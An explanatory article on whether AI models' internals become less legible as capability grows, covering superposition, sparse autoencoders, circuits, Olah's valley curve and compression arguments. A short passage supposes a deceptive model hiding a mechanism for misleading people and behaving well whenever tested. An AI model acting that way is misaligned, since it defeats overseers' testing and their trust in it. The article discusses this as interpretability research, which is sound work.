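# Does the human legibility of AI models' internals decline as the models grow more capable?

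## What is inside a model, and what makes it legible?

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Developers choose its structure and training data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts its parameters until its outputs are good. The parameters are the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Developers mostly don't know how the finished network does its job. Interpretability is the research that tries to find out, by studying the network's internal activity as well as its outputs.

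Researchers disagree about whether this work gets harder as networks become more capable. A stronger network might compute with concepts that are more compressed, more abstract or unfamiliar to people. But it might also drop the muddled rules of thumb that make a weak network confusing, and use concepts that people share.

The disagreement is about legibility, which is how well a specified reader, with specified tools and effort, can understand the internals of a model (a trained network). The definition includes the reader, tools and effort because all three affect legibility. For example, a page of Hungarian is legible to people who read Hungarian, and it becomes fairly legible to others once they have a dictionary and a few hours.

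### Activations, neurons and features

Answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires an intermediate step, identifying the state as Texas, which the question never mentions. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through the stacked layers of its neural network. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer below. The numbers computed for one input are called the network's activations. A neuron is one unit of the network and has one activation value per token.

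Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input. To check whether the model works out "Texas" before answering "Austin", they could look for a neuron that is active only when Texas is relevant.

That search usually fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports finding a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

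A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that appears to stand for one thing, whether or not it lines up with a neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a small network to store five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were nearly always present, but it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

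Suppose one of those five features is Texas. The labels below are invented, but the numbers are those of a regular pentagon.

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along the Texas direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Cooking | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Earthquakes | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Sarcasm | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Python code | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

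Neuron 1 is active for Texas and also, less strongly, for Python code, so it is polysemantic. The last column shows readings along the Texas direction instead of from separate neurons, and Texas stands out clearly. The network can cut the negative readings to zero, which leaves a false trace of 0.31 whenever cooking or code comes up. If both came up together, the trace would be 0.62, and Texas would begin to look present when it wasn't. Sharing neurons between features in this way works only because each feature is rare. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, with room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other.

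Elhage and colleagues deliberately avoid defining a feature as something people understand, because if AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, relies on a chemical pattern unknown to science, that pattern should count too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. It treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

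### Tools for finding features and tracing their use

If features share neurons, someone has to pull them apart again. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two parts. The encoder takes a set of activations and computes a strength for each entry in a large dictionary of features, setting most of them to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the directions of the entries that remain. In symbols, the SAE rewrites the activations $x$ as

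$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where each $d_i$ is the direction of one dictionary feature, $f_i$ is its strength on this input, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the sum of two quantities. One is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the features fail to reproduce. The other is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features in use and so pushes the SAE to explain each input with few of them. The two pull against each other: a heavier penalty gives shorter explanations that leave more out.

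On the Dallas question, a good SAE would replace a long list of uninformative neuron values with a short list of active features, one of them Texas. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with fewer than 300 active on an average token.

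A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations, such as whether a text concerns Texas. Because a probe needs labelled examples, it can find only properties that somebody already thought to look for. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it.

Researchers test which components a model uses by changing them and observing the effect. Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what the model can no longer do. If the Texas feature matters, setting it to zero should make "Austin" less likely. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a well-known circuit for the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for Dallas lead to features for Texas,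 which combine with the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because a model that had only memorised the pairing of Dallas and Austin would not have responded that way.

### Five things that "legible" can mean

The question "is the model legible?" combines at least five separate questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

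To test whether a person can tell what a unit stands for, Bricken and colleagues had a member of their team score neurons and SAE features without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the scorer couldn't form a guess about what it stood for. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The scorer looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one checks only the examples that activate them most. Scoring by hand was slow and covered only 162 units, so the team also had Claude write an explanation of each unit and then predict, from the explanation alone, how active the unit would be on new text. The explanation score measures how well these predictions match the real activations. Features scored higher than neurons on this measure too.

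The names given to features are not fully reliable. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, which suggests that some labels depend as much on the SAE as on the model. A name also doesn't establish what the model uses a feature for. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that a model's knowing about lies is different from its lying.

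Bricken and colleagues wrote that the question they were "least able to answer" was how much of the model's activity the named units cover. When they replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions survived. A much larger dictionary, with a lighter sparsity penalty, reached 94.5%. They expected each further gain to require more features than the last. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but this is a different measure, so the lower percentage is not evidence of a decline from the small model to the large one.

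Templeton and colleagues found that the model could list every London borough, but their largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. This gap doesn't exactly measure what the SAE missed, because a model can express one concept by combining others. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to pick out New York City.

A model's legibility also depends on whether people can follow a computation from input to output, which they may be unable to do even if they understand each part. People did so with the Dallas circuit, though Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Most methods also explain only how the model produced one particular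 token, which falls far short of explaining an extended piece of reasoning.

Legibility also depends on how much effort reading takes. In March 2025, by Anthropic's account, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, while models were already producing chains of reasoning thousands of words long. Circuits that people could understand may therefore go unread. Software can take over some of this work. *ADAG* (2026) automates the tracing, grouping and description of circuits for questions like the Dallas one, which people had previously interpreted by hand. Automated reading can still be expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that using a language model to simulate 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost at least $12,500.

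When an AI system writes the explanations, we need to distinguish the explainer model, which does the interpreting, from the subject model, which is the one under study. The person reads the explainer's text and may never look at an activation. An unaided person and a person with an explainer model can therefore reach opposite verdicts on whether the same network is legible, and both can be right. Measured legibility may also rise from one year to another entirely because explainer models improved. Barez and colleagues warn of a gap between faithfulness and understandability, where evaluations that reward clear and informative explanations can favour persuasive ones over true ones. They want researchers to test separately whether an explanation makes sense to people and whether it matches what the model does.

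### Capability is not scale

Capability is how well a model performs tasks. Scale is the number of parameters it has, or the amount of data and computation used to train it. The two usually rise together, but not always. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is more accurate than AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, but has roughly a tenth as many parameters.

Because parameter count is easy to vary, a typical experiment takes a family of models that differ only in size and asks whether the larger ones are harder to read. This tests the effect of size, but it is at best an indirect test of capability, since extra parameters can themselves affect legibility. Chris Olah, one of the founders of this line of research, gives an example in the forum discussion *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, which is about his old sketch of legibility rising and falling as models get stronger.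 A larger model has more neurons, so it may in some cases store fewer features in superposition, which would make it easier to read for reasons that have little to do with its capability. Olah also suggests that a harder training set, or some peculiarity of vision models, could produce the same pattern.

Better data or further training can also make a model far more capable at the same size, and a study that varies only parameter count can't show what that does to the model's internals. A direct test would compare models by how well they perform, then check that differences in size, data and architecture don't explain the result.

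### More understood, and a smaller share

Even once capability and legibility are defined, "declining" is ambiguous, because the amount researchers understand can grow while the share they understand shrinks. Suppose a small model contains 100 mechanisms, of which researchers understand 80, and a large model contains 10,000, of which they understand 3,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to count mechanisms in a real model. In this example, the number of mechanisms understood grows more than 37-fold, but the share understood drops from 80% to 30%, and the number that nobody understands rises from 20 to 7,000.

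A commenter in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* raised the possibility that as language models get stronger, the number of capabilities people can interpret might rise while the share of all capabilities they can interpret keeps falling. People can understand nearly everything a tiny model does, but it does very little. An optimist looking at the number and a pessimist looking at the share could both be correct about the same results.

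Whether the number or the share of understood mechanisms matters more depends on the purpose. For learning new science from a model, or fixing one fault, 3,000 understood mechanisms are more useful than 80. Detecting deception depends on the share, because a mechanism for misleading people could be among the 7,000 that nobody understands, and explaining the others would not expose it. Watching the model's behaviour may not expose it either, since a deceptive model could behave well whenever it is tested.

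## Where did the idea come from that legibility rises and then falls?

The idea comes from a graph that Chris Olah sketched for a talk in about 2017. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation of Olah's beliefs, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments.

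The graph plots a model's interpretability against its strength. Interpretability starts high, drops, climbs to a peak near human-level performance, and then drops again.

### Four stretches of the curve

The simplest models are at the left, and Hubinger's example is linear regression. A regression that predicts house prices multiplies each fact about a house by a fixed number and adds up the results. A person can look at the number for floor area and see how much an extra square metre adds to the predicted price.

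Somewhat stronger models fall into the valley, which Olah attributed to "confused abstractions". These models lack the capacity to express the concepts their task requires, so they use rough substitutes. For example, a weak image classifier that can't represent the concept of a dog might add up evidence from brown fur, green grass and a certain curve, which would work on most photographs. A person looking inside would find nothing that corresponds to "dog", or to any other concept with a name.

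With more capacity, a model can replace the substitutes with the real concept, and legibility rises again. The evidence in 2019 was that InceptionV1 seemed more interpretable than the weaker AlexNet. Olah later gave more observations in *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, starting with networks that recognise handwritten digits. A network with no hidden layer (no neurons between the pixels and the answer) was easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer was very hard. Larger networks trained on digits or tiny photographs were perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet was noticeably better, with quite a few neurons that people could recognise, and InceptionV1 was better still.

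Olah said that these observations were neither rigorous nor systematic. AlexNet and InceptionV1 differ in architecture as well as capability, so the comparison can't show which difference made InceptionV1 easier to read. Olah estimated in *Interpretability*, his 2021 call for research proposals, that researchers had reverse engineered only about 30% of the neurons even in InceptionV1, the more interpretable of the two. He still called InceptionV1 by far the closest thing to a fully reverse-engineered model.

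Olah expected legibility to stop rising around human-level performance. After that, he thought, models would move to concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien, meaning well defined but not ones people already had. This predicted decline was a hypothesis with no observations behind it. The earlier rise doesn't support it either, because legibility would rise if better models found the right concepts for a task, but it would fall only if those concepts eventually stopped being human ones.

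Hubinger concluded that interpretability should be useful all the way up to AGI, and suspected that the final drop in legibility would disappear if AI helped people interpret the models.

### How hard are alien concepts to understand?

A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero belonged on the graph. AlphaGo Zero is a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Olah replied that he could only speculate without studying it, but thought it must have abstractions that human players don't have or anticipate. He didn't consider this unusual, since he had already learned a lot from ordinary image classifiers about how to tell dog breeds apart.

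He hoped that people could still understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions if they put in the effort. He pictured the downward slope as consisting of concepts that are extremely useful once learned but "take more and more effort to understand". On this reading, legibility falls at the end of the curve for a reader with a fixed amount of time, but a reader with unlimited time might not see a decline.

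This fits Olah's wider optimism. He compared interpretability to reverse compilation, which turns a program's machine instructions back into code that people can read. He thought the code for a neural network might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but could still be understandable and faithful to the network. Gabriel Goh, a colleague on his team, suggested a working definition in which the code is faithful if it can replace the network with no loss of accuracy.

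The total effort of reading a model depends on how many concepts it has as well as how hard each one is to understand. If a stronger model has ten times as many concepts, and each takes five times as long for a person to learn, reading the whole model takes fifty times as long. Even if people could in principle understand every concept, understanding the whole model could take far more work than anyone could do.

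Go also provided an early test of whether people would learn alien concepts by looking inside a model. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, discussed it in a review of Hubinger's post about a year after it was published. Human players had learned a good deal from strong Go programs, such as which corner sequences favour which side, but from the programs' moves and estimated chances of winning. Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from studying the programs' internals. As far as he knew, nobody had even established whether the programs understood the mathematical theory of the late endgame, which would be relatively easy to check for because people have already worked it out. He couldn't tell whether the method had failed or too few people had tried it.

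### Familiar concepts can still be hard to find

Filan's main objection applies even where the curve is high. People may be unable to recover a model's concepts from its parameters and activations, even if they would find those concepts easy to understand. Similarly, people understand each other's concepts well, but neuroscientists can't recover all the details of those concepts from a brain's wiring and chemistry. So even if stronger models converge on human concepts, their internals could remain difficult to read.

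Filan also doubted that the concepts in image classifiers were as familiar as they looked. Researchers often study a neuron by searching for an image that activates it as strongly as possible. If the search covers a wide enough range of images, the result is bizarre and looks like nothing in particular. He took this as a sign that people don't really understand what the neurons represent. A less pessimistic reading is that a label such as "dog" is right for ordinary photographs but wrong for strange inputs. Such a label would be good enough for many purposes, but not for predicting what a model will do in unfamiliar situations.

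By the time of the review, Olah's team had published detailed accounts of circuits in image classifiers. The team had inspected weights (the parameters that set the strength of connections between neurons) by hand, and Filan didn't expect this approach to scale. Olah agreed in 2021 that scaling was the main weakness of the work. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered contained about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a modern language model. Olah hoped networks would turn out to have regularities that make them quicker to understand. For example, some image classifiers detect the same shape at many angles using rotated copies of one circuit, so a person who understands one copy understands them all. Such symmetries can simplify circuits in the early layers by as much as a factor of 50.

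Sparse autoencoders have since resolved part of Filan's objection, because they find recognisable features without anyone inspecting the weights by hand. But finding features doesn't explain how the model computes with them. When features share neurons, the weights can appear to connect two unrelated features, just as cooking left a false trace of Texas in the pentagon example. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) called these spurious connections a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to understanding its circuits in general.

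### Tiny language models don't fit the pattern

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, questioned whether the valley exists in language models. Nearly all modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Nanda's objection, quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, is that transformers with a single layer are easier to interpret than large ones. Olah, by contrast, had found that tiny image models were very hard to read.

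The person who started the discussion suggested that both could be right. One-layer transformers might be simple enough to belong at the far left of the curve, and the large language models of the time might still have been in the valley. If so, legibility would improve once models became strong enough.

This defence can explain away any decline, because the graph's horizontal axis has no units. Whenever researchers find larger models harder to read, someone can say that the models haven't reached the bottom of the valley yet. To test the curve, researchers would need to know in advance where human-level performance falls on the axis, and for a language model there may be no such point. According to the same discussion, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was already superhuman in some respects but much worse than people in others. One model could therefore use confused concepts for one task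 and alien concepts for another.

Nanda's comparison also depends on what counts as understanding. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the AI alignment research organisation ARC, is a collection of tiny networks for testing very demanding kinds of interpretability. One network has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what several of its neurons compute, but couldn't turn this into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy from its structure alone. The largest network in the collection that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. By this standard even most tiny models are illegible, and the high legibility at the left end of the curve applies to almost no models. Small transformers can still be easier to understand than large ones, as Nanda claims, even if nobody understands them completely.

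### Other explanations for the valley

Olah joined the discussion later and said that people shouldn't take the graph too seriously, because it had always expressed a vague intuition that might or might not be true. He still thought that models sometimes become harder to understand and then easier, but he now considered confused abstractions only one of several possible reasons, and he suspected a mixture of them.

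Another possible explanation is overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of patterns that apply to new ones. AlexNet and InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs that is much harder to overfit than a set of handwritten digits. Their neurons might be easier to recognise for that reason alone. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), which studies a network that plays a video game with automatically generated levels, offers some support. It proposes that game-playing models become more interpretable as their training environments become more diverse, and gives evidence that interpretability is related to how well a model copes with new levels.

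The valley could also come from superposition, if the later image classifiers happened to store fewer features in shared neurons. Olah thought superposition was the main obstacle in language models. Their features tend to be sparser than those of vision models, meaning each one is active on fewer inputs and can share neurons more easily.

Overfitting and superposition can reinforce each other. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained toy models on datasets of different sizes. The models stored individual training examples in superposition when they had little data, and general features when they had more. An overfitted model might be hard to read because it packs many memorised examples into the same neurons.

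These explanations lead to different predictions about what should happen as models improve. In 2021, Olah listed as open questions whether networks become less polysemantic when they are larger, or when their training data is more varied or harder. The table shows what each explanation implies, taken alone.

| Change | Confused abstractions | Overfitting | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| More neurons, with the same data and performance | No change | No easier, and perhaps harder | Easier to read |
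| More varied data, with the same number of neurons | Easier only if the model learns better concepts | Easier to read | Harder if the model has more features to store |
| Researchers separate the features with an SAE | The features are still muddled | Many features stand for single training examples | The features become clear |
| Performance passes human level | Concepts become unfamiliar, if the best ones aren't human | No particular effect | No particular effect |

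Bricken and colleagues found higher scores for SAE features than for neurons, which suggests that many of their model's concepts were clear all along but obscured by superposition. Some muddled concepts may remain in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reproduce.

We have reason to expect legibility to peak near human level only if confused abstractions caused the pattern that Olah saw and models past that level use concepts alien to humans. If overfitting or superposition caused the pattern instead, legibility could keep rising past human level or start falling well before it, depending on the data and the number of neurons.

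Finally, Olah raised the possibility that the pattern is specific to vision models, or even to the ones he studied. Another participant in the discussion guessed that this might be because language models receive discrete tokens, which lend themselves to clean, logical procedures, while image models need many parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. If the pattern is specific to vision models, the curve can't be used to predict how legible language models will be. Olah had acknowledged in the 2019 comments that his methods might fail on models that use language, make plans or are very large, but he pointed out that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models.

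Even for vision models, the rise in legibility from AlexNet to InceptionV1 may not have continued. *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that none of the newer models tested was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

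## Does efficient compression make a network harder to read?

Olah's curve predicts a final fall in legibility only for models that go past human level. Information theory offers a reason to expect a fall in less capable models too. An efficient code looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know the code, and training pushes networks to use their neurons efficiently. If stronger models are more efficient, their internals should look more like noise.

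### Why an efficient code looks random

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, illustrated efficient coding with a source that produces four symbols, some more often than others. Giving the common symbols shorter binary codes takes fewer digits on average than using two digits for every symbol.

| Symbol | Probability | Obvious code | Efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
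| B | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |

The efficient code uses an average of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 binary digits (bits) per symbol, which is the lowest average possible for any code.

An eavesdropper who intercepts a long message in the obvious code will notice that about 69% of the digits are 0, which is a first clue to how the code works. In the efficient code, half the digits are 0 and each digit is independent of the ones before it, so the message looks like a series of coin flips. The eavesdropper can't tell where one symbol ends and the next begins, but someone with the table above can easily read 10011100110 as BADAAC.

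The pattern that served as a clue in the obvious code also made it inefficient. Any pattern lets a reader partly predict the next digit, and a partly predictable digit carries less than one bit of information. A perfectly efficient code therefore has no patterns.

Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004), in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, extended this result to radio by showing that the signal carrying the most information for a given amount of energy has the same spectrum as black-body radiation, the glow that a warm object gives off. A listener who doesn't know the format can't distinguish the two. But *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) points out that this assumes none of the signal is lost on the way. An efficient sender would skip the frequencies that interstellar matter absorbs most, and the sharp gaps would show that the signal was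 artificial. A code that has to work under real conditions can therefore keep some visible structure.

### How training packs features into shared neurons

A network has a limited number of neurons, and training adjusts it to reduce its loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are. Storing one more useful feature reduces the loss, as long as the new feature doesn't interfere too much with the others. Training therefore favours superposition when features are rare enough. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) extends this reasoning to circuits, arguing that if networks benefit from learning as many circuits as possible, they will probably compute them in the most compressed way they can.

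In the pentagon example, five features fit into two dimensions, and spaces with more dimensions can hold far more. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*, and features stored along these directions barely interfere with each other.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many neurons a layer needs if a linear probe must be able to read every feature. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are $m$ possible features, at most $k$ of them are active at once, and none has a strength above 1. The reading for one feature is its true strength plus some interference from each of the other active features. If no two directions overlap by more than $\epsilon/k$,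 the total interference can't exceed $k \times \epsilon/k = \epsilon$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ has to grow with the square of $k$. Allowing for the worst pair among all $m$ features adds a logarithm:

$$d \approx C\,\frac{k^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log m$$

where $C$ is a constant. Going from a thousand possible features to a million only doubles the number of neurons needed. Doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples it. Garg and colleagues also proved that no other arrangement of directions can do much better.

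In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks while controlling how many features the networks stored in superposition. Among networks with the same number of dimensions, those with more superposition had lower loss. When superposition was strong, loss was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, because the squared overlap between feature directions shrinks at that rate.

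They then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions raised to the power of 0.91, close to the power of 1 expected from the toy networks. At that rate, doubling the number of dimensions cuts this part of the loss by about 47%. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could encourage superposition so that small models match larger ones. If this works, a way to improve a model without enlarging it would also make its neurons harder to read.

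Their evidence from real models comes only from the language-model head, the final step that turns activations into predictions of the next token. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps there. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that this approach leaves out the intermediate layers, where interpretability researchers usually look for concepts.

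Liu and colleagues also found strong superposition in all the language models they tested, including the small ones. Heavy compression is therefore not limited to very capable models, and people have found readable features in language models despite it. A wider model should have less interference between any two features, so it becomes harder to read only if it stores enough additional features to outweigh that reduction.

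### Can a person understand something so large?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott made a related argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), based on the model's size rather than how it stores features. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably make the model far smaller. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

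Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can summarise a model by its main features, but they worry that a summary leaves out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle those cases, and the risks often arise in them.

This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation to fit in a paragraph. But something can be impossible to summarise and still be easy to read. A telephone directory can't be reduced to a paragraph, because no rule predicts who has which number, but anyone can look up an entry. Part of what a language model stores is probably like this. The fact that Austin is the capital of Texas doesn't follow from any shorter rule, yet researchers could still find the features involved. They need only the relevant features to explain one behaviour, but they would have to examine everything the model stores to show that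 it contains nothing dangerous, and the model's size is a serious obstacle to that.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often behave largely the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a reason to study patterns across many neurons instead of individual components. It is also evidence that networks are far from the perfectly efficient codes of information theory, because deleting a large piece of a tightly compressed file would normally ruin it. A network that still works without a layer contains a lot of redundancy, which gives researchers patterns to find.

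Their preferred method, representation engineering, looks for patterns of activity that correspond to properties such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. This still involves reading the model's internals, but at a coarser level. So even if they are right that a full account of the mechanisms is out of reach, some kinds of legibility would remain.

### A network has to compute with its code

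A compressed file doesn't need to be readable, because a program unpacks it before anyone uses it. A network has no separate unpacking stage, so each layer has to work directly with the activations it receives.

In a typical layer, each neuron multiplies the incoming activations by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function such as setting negative totals to zero. Elhage and colleagues argue that this favours features that are directions, because a neuron can pick out such a feature in one step, while extracting a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers. Directions are also easier for people to find, because a linear probe uses the same multiplication and addition.

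Storing features this way takes many neurons. Garg and colleagues compare it with a code that a slower, nonlinear procedure could unpack, for which the number of neurons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once, instead of with its square. A network that keeps its features easy for the next layer to read therefore gives up much of the possible compression. Not every feature has to be a single direction, though. Shi and colleagues cite language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions.

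A code that is easy for the next layer to use may still be hard for people to discover. Training adjusts the layers together, so each layer's weights suit the directions it receives, but researchers start without knowing those directions. Shi and colleagues explain that reading features from a known code is a separate problem from working out an unknown one, and that an SAE can reproduce activations accurately without finding the features the network uses.

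Researchers have a large advantage over Shannon's eavesdropper, who sees only the coded message, because they can choose the network's inputs and alter its activations. An eavesdropper who could choose what the sender encodes, such as AAAA and then AAAB, would soon work out the code table.

### Storing features is cheaper than computing them

The exponential number of available directions also overstates how many features a reader is likely to face, because a network has to compute its features as well as store them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that for a broad class of problems, a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. The network needs parameters to specify how to compute each feature, and connecting $n$ neurons to $n$ others provides only $n^2$ parameters. The paper concludes that the number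 of parameters is a good guide to the number of features a network computes.

This limit applies to a network design that must be able to handle every task in a large family, and Shi and colleagues warn that it doesn't restrict a network built for one particular function. But even in the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, which only had to store features, the number of features learned grew in proportion to the number of dimensions, not exponentially. The number of features in a large model should therefore grow more like the number of parameters than exponentially with width, though a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would still have a great many.

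Training doesn't always find a compressed way to compute. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on a 50-neuron network that had to replace negative numbers with zero for each of 100 separate inputs. When trained with the usual squared error, the network handled half the inputs well and ignored the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got it to handle all 100 by penalising large errors more heavily. The network then used 5 to 7 neurons for each input, and each neuron helped process 10 to 12 inputs.

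Labeling those neurons one at a time would have shown that every one was polysemantic. The researchers worked out the code by looking at groups of neurons instead. When they moved one input's activation pattern to the neurons that represented another input, the network's strongest output switched to match in every pair they tested. People could therefore read the network despite its heavy compression, but it was tiny and its task was known, so the result shows only that compression doesn't make a code unreadable by itself.

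### Efficiency can make a code easier to find

There is also a theoretical reason why efficiency might help readers. Many codes are equally efficient for Shannon's four symbols. For example, swapping every 0 and 1 in the table produces another code that is just as good, and the coded message gives no reason to prefer either. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) shows that the situation is different if a model builds its activations from a dictionary of directions and uses only a few of them for each input.

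Their theorem assumes that the features occur in a rich enough variety of combinations. In that case, only one dictionary is efficient. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features on some input.

They illustrate this with a person who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree beside a sidewalk. The person could save a word by calling the scene a "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own. With separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", the person can describe more situations using fewer words. In the same way, a dictionary optimized for efficiency tends towards the basic features from which the model builds its activations.

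Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In the dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger dictionary. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26–59% of the features matched between any two SAEs.

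These results are evidence against the worry that SAE features are mostly products of the SAE. But a substantial minority of features didn't persist, and models that generate text may behave differently from embedding models. The theorem also doesn't establish whether people would understand the features. If a superhuman model had a unique dictionary, different research teams could all find it and still not understand many of its entries.

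### A network that replaced memorisation with a rule

The best compression often comes from finding a rule, and people can write rules down. For example, a short formula generates all the digits of π, even though they look random. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example in a neural network.

Researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the hand passes 12 and starts again. Their version had 113 positions instead of 12, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. They trained the network on 30% of the pairs. At first it memorised these and did badly on the others. Much later in training, it became accurate on the pairs it had never seen.

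The researchers worked out how. The network treats each number as a position on a dial and represents it by the sine and cosine of an angle. For a number $a$, the angle is $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. It then combines the two numbers $a$ and $b$ using standard trigonometric identities, such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This gives the position of the sum on the dial. A full turn brings the dial back to where it started, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113. Finally, the network scores each possible answer $c$ by computing $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which equals 1 when $c$ is correct.

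One dial isn't enough, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network adds up the scores from five dials that turn at different speeds ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5, and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

The researchers checked this account by removing individual frequencies (values of $k$) from the network's computation. Removing any of the five important ones worsened its performance, but removing the others did not.

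Nobody designed this method, and people don't add numbers this way, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow it. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which pushed the network towards a compact solution. After the network learned the rule, it lost what it had memorised. In this case, better compression made the network both more capable and easier to explain.

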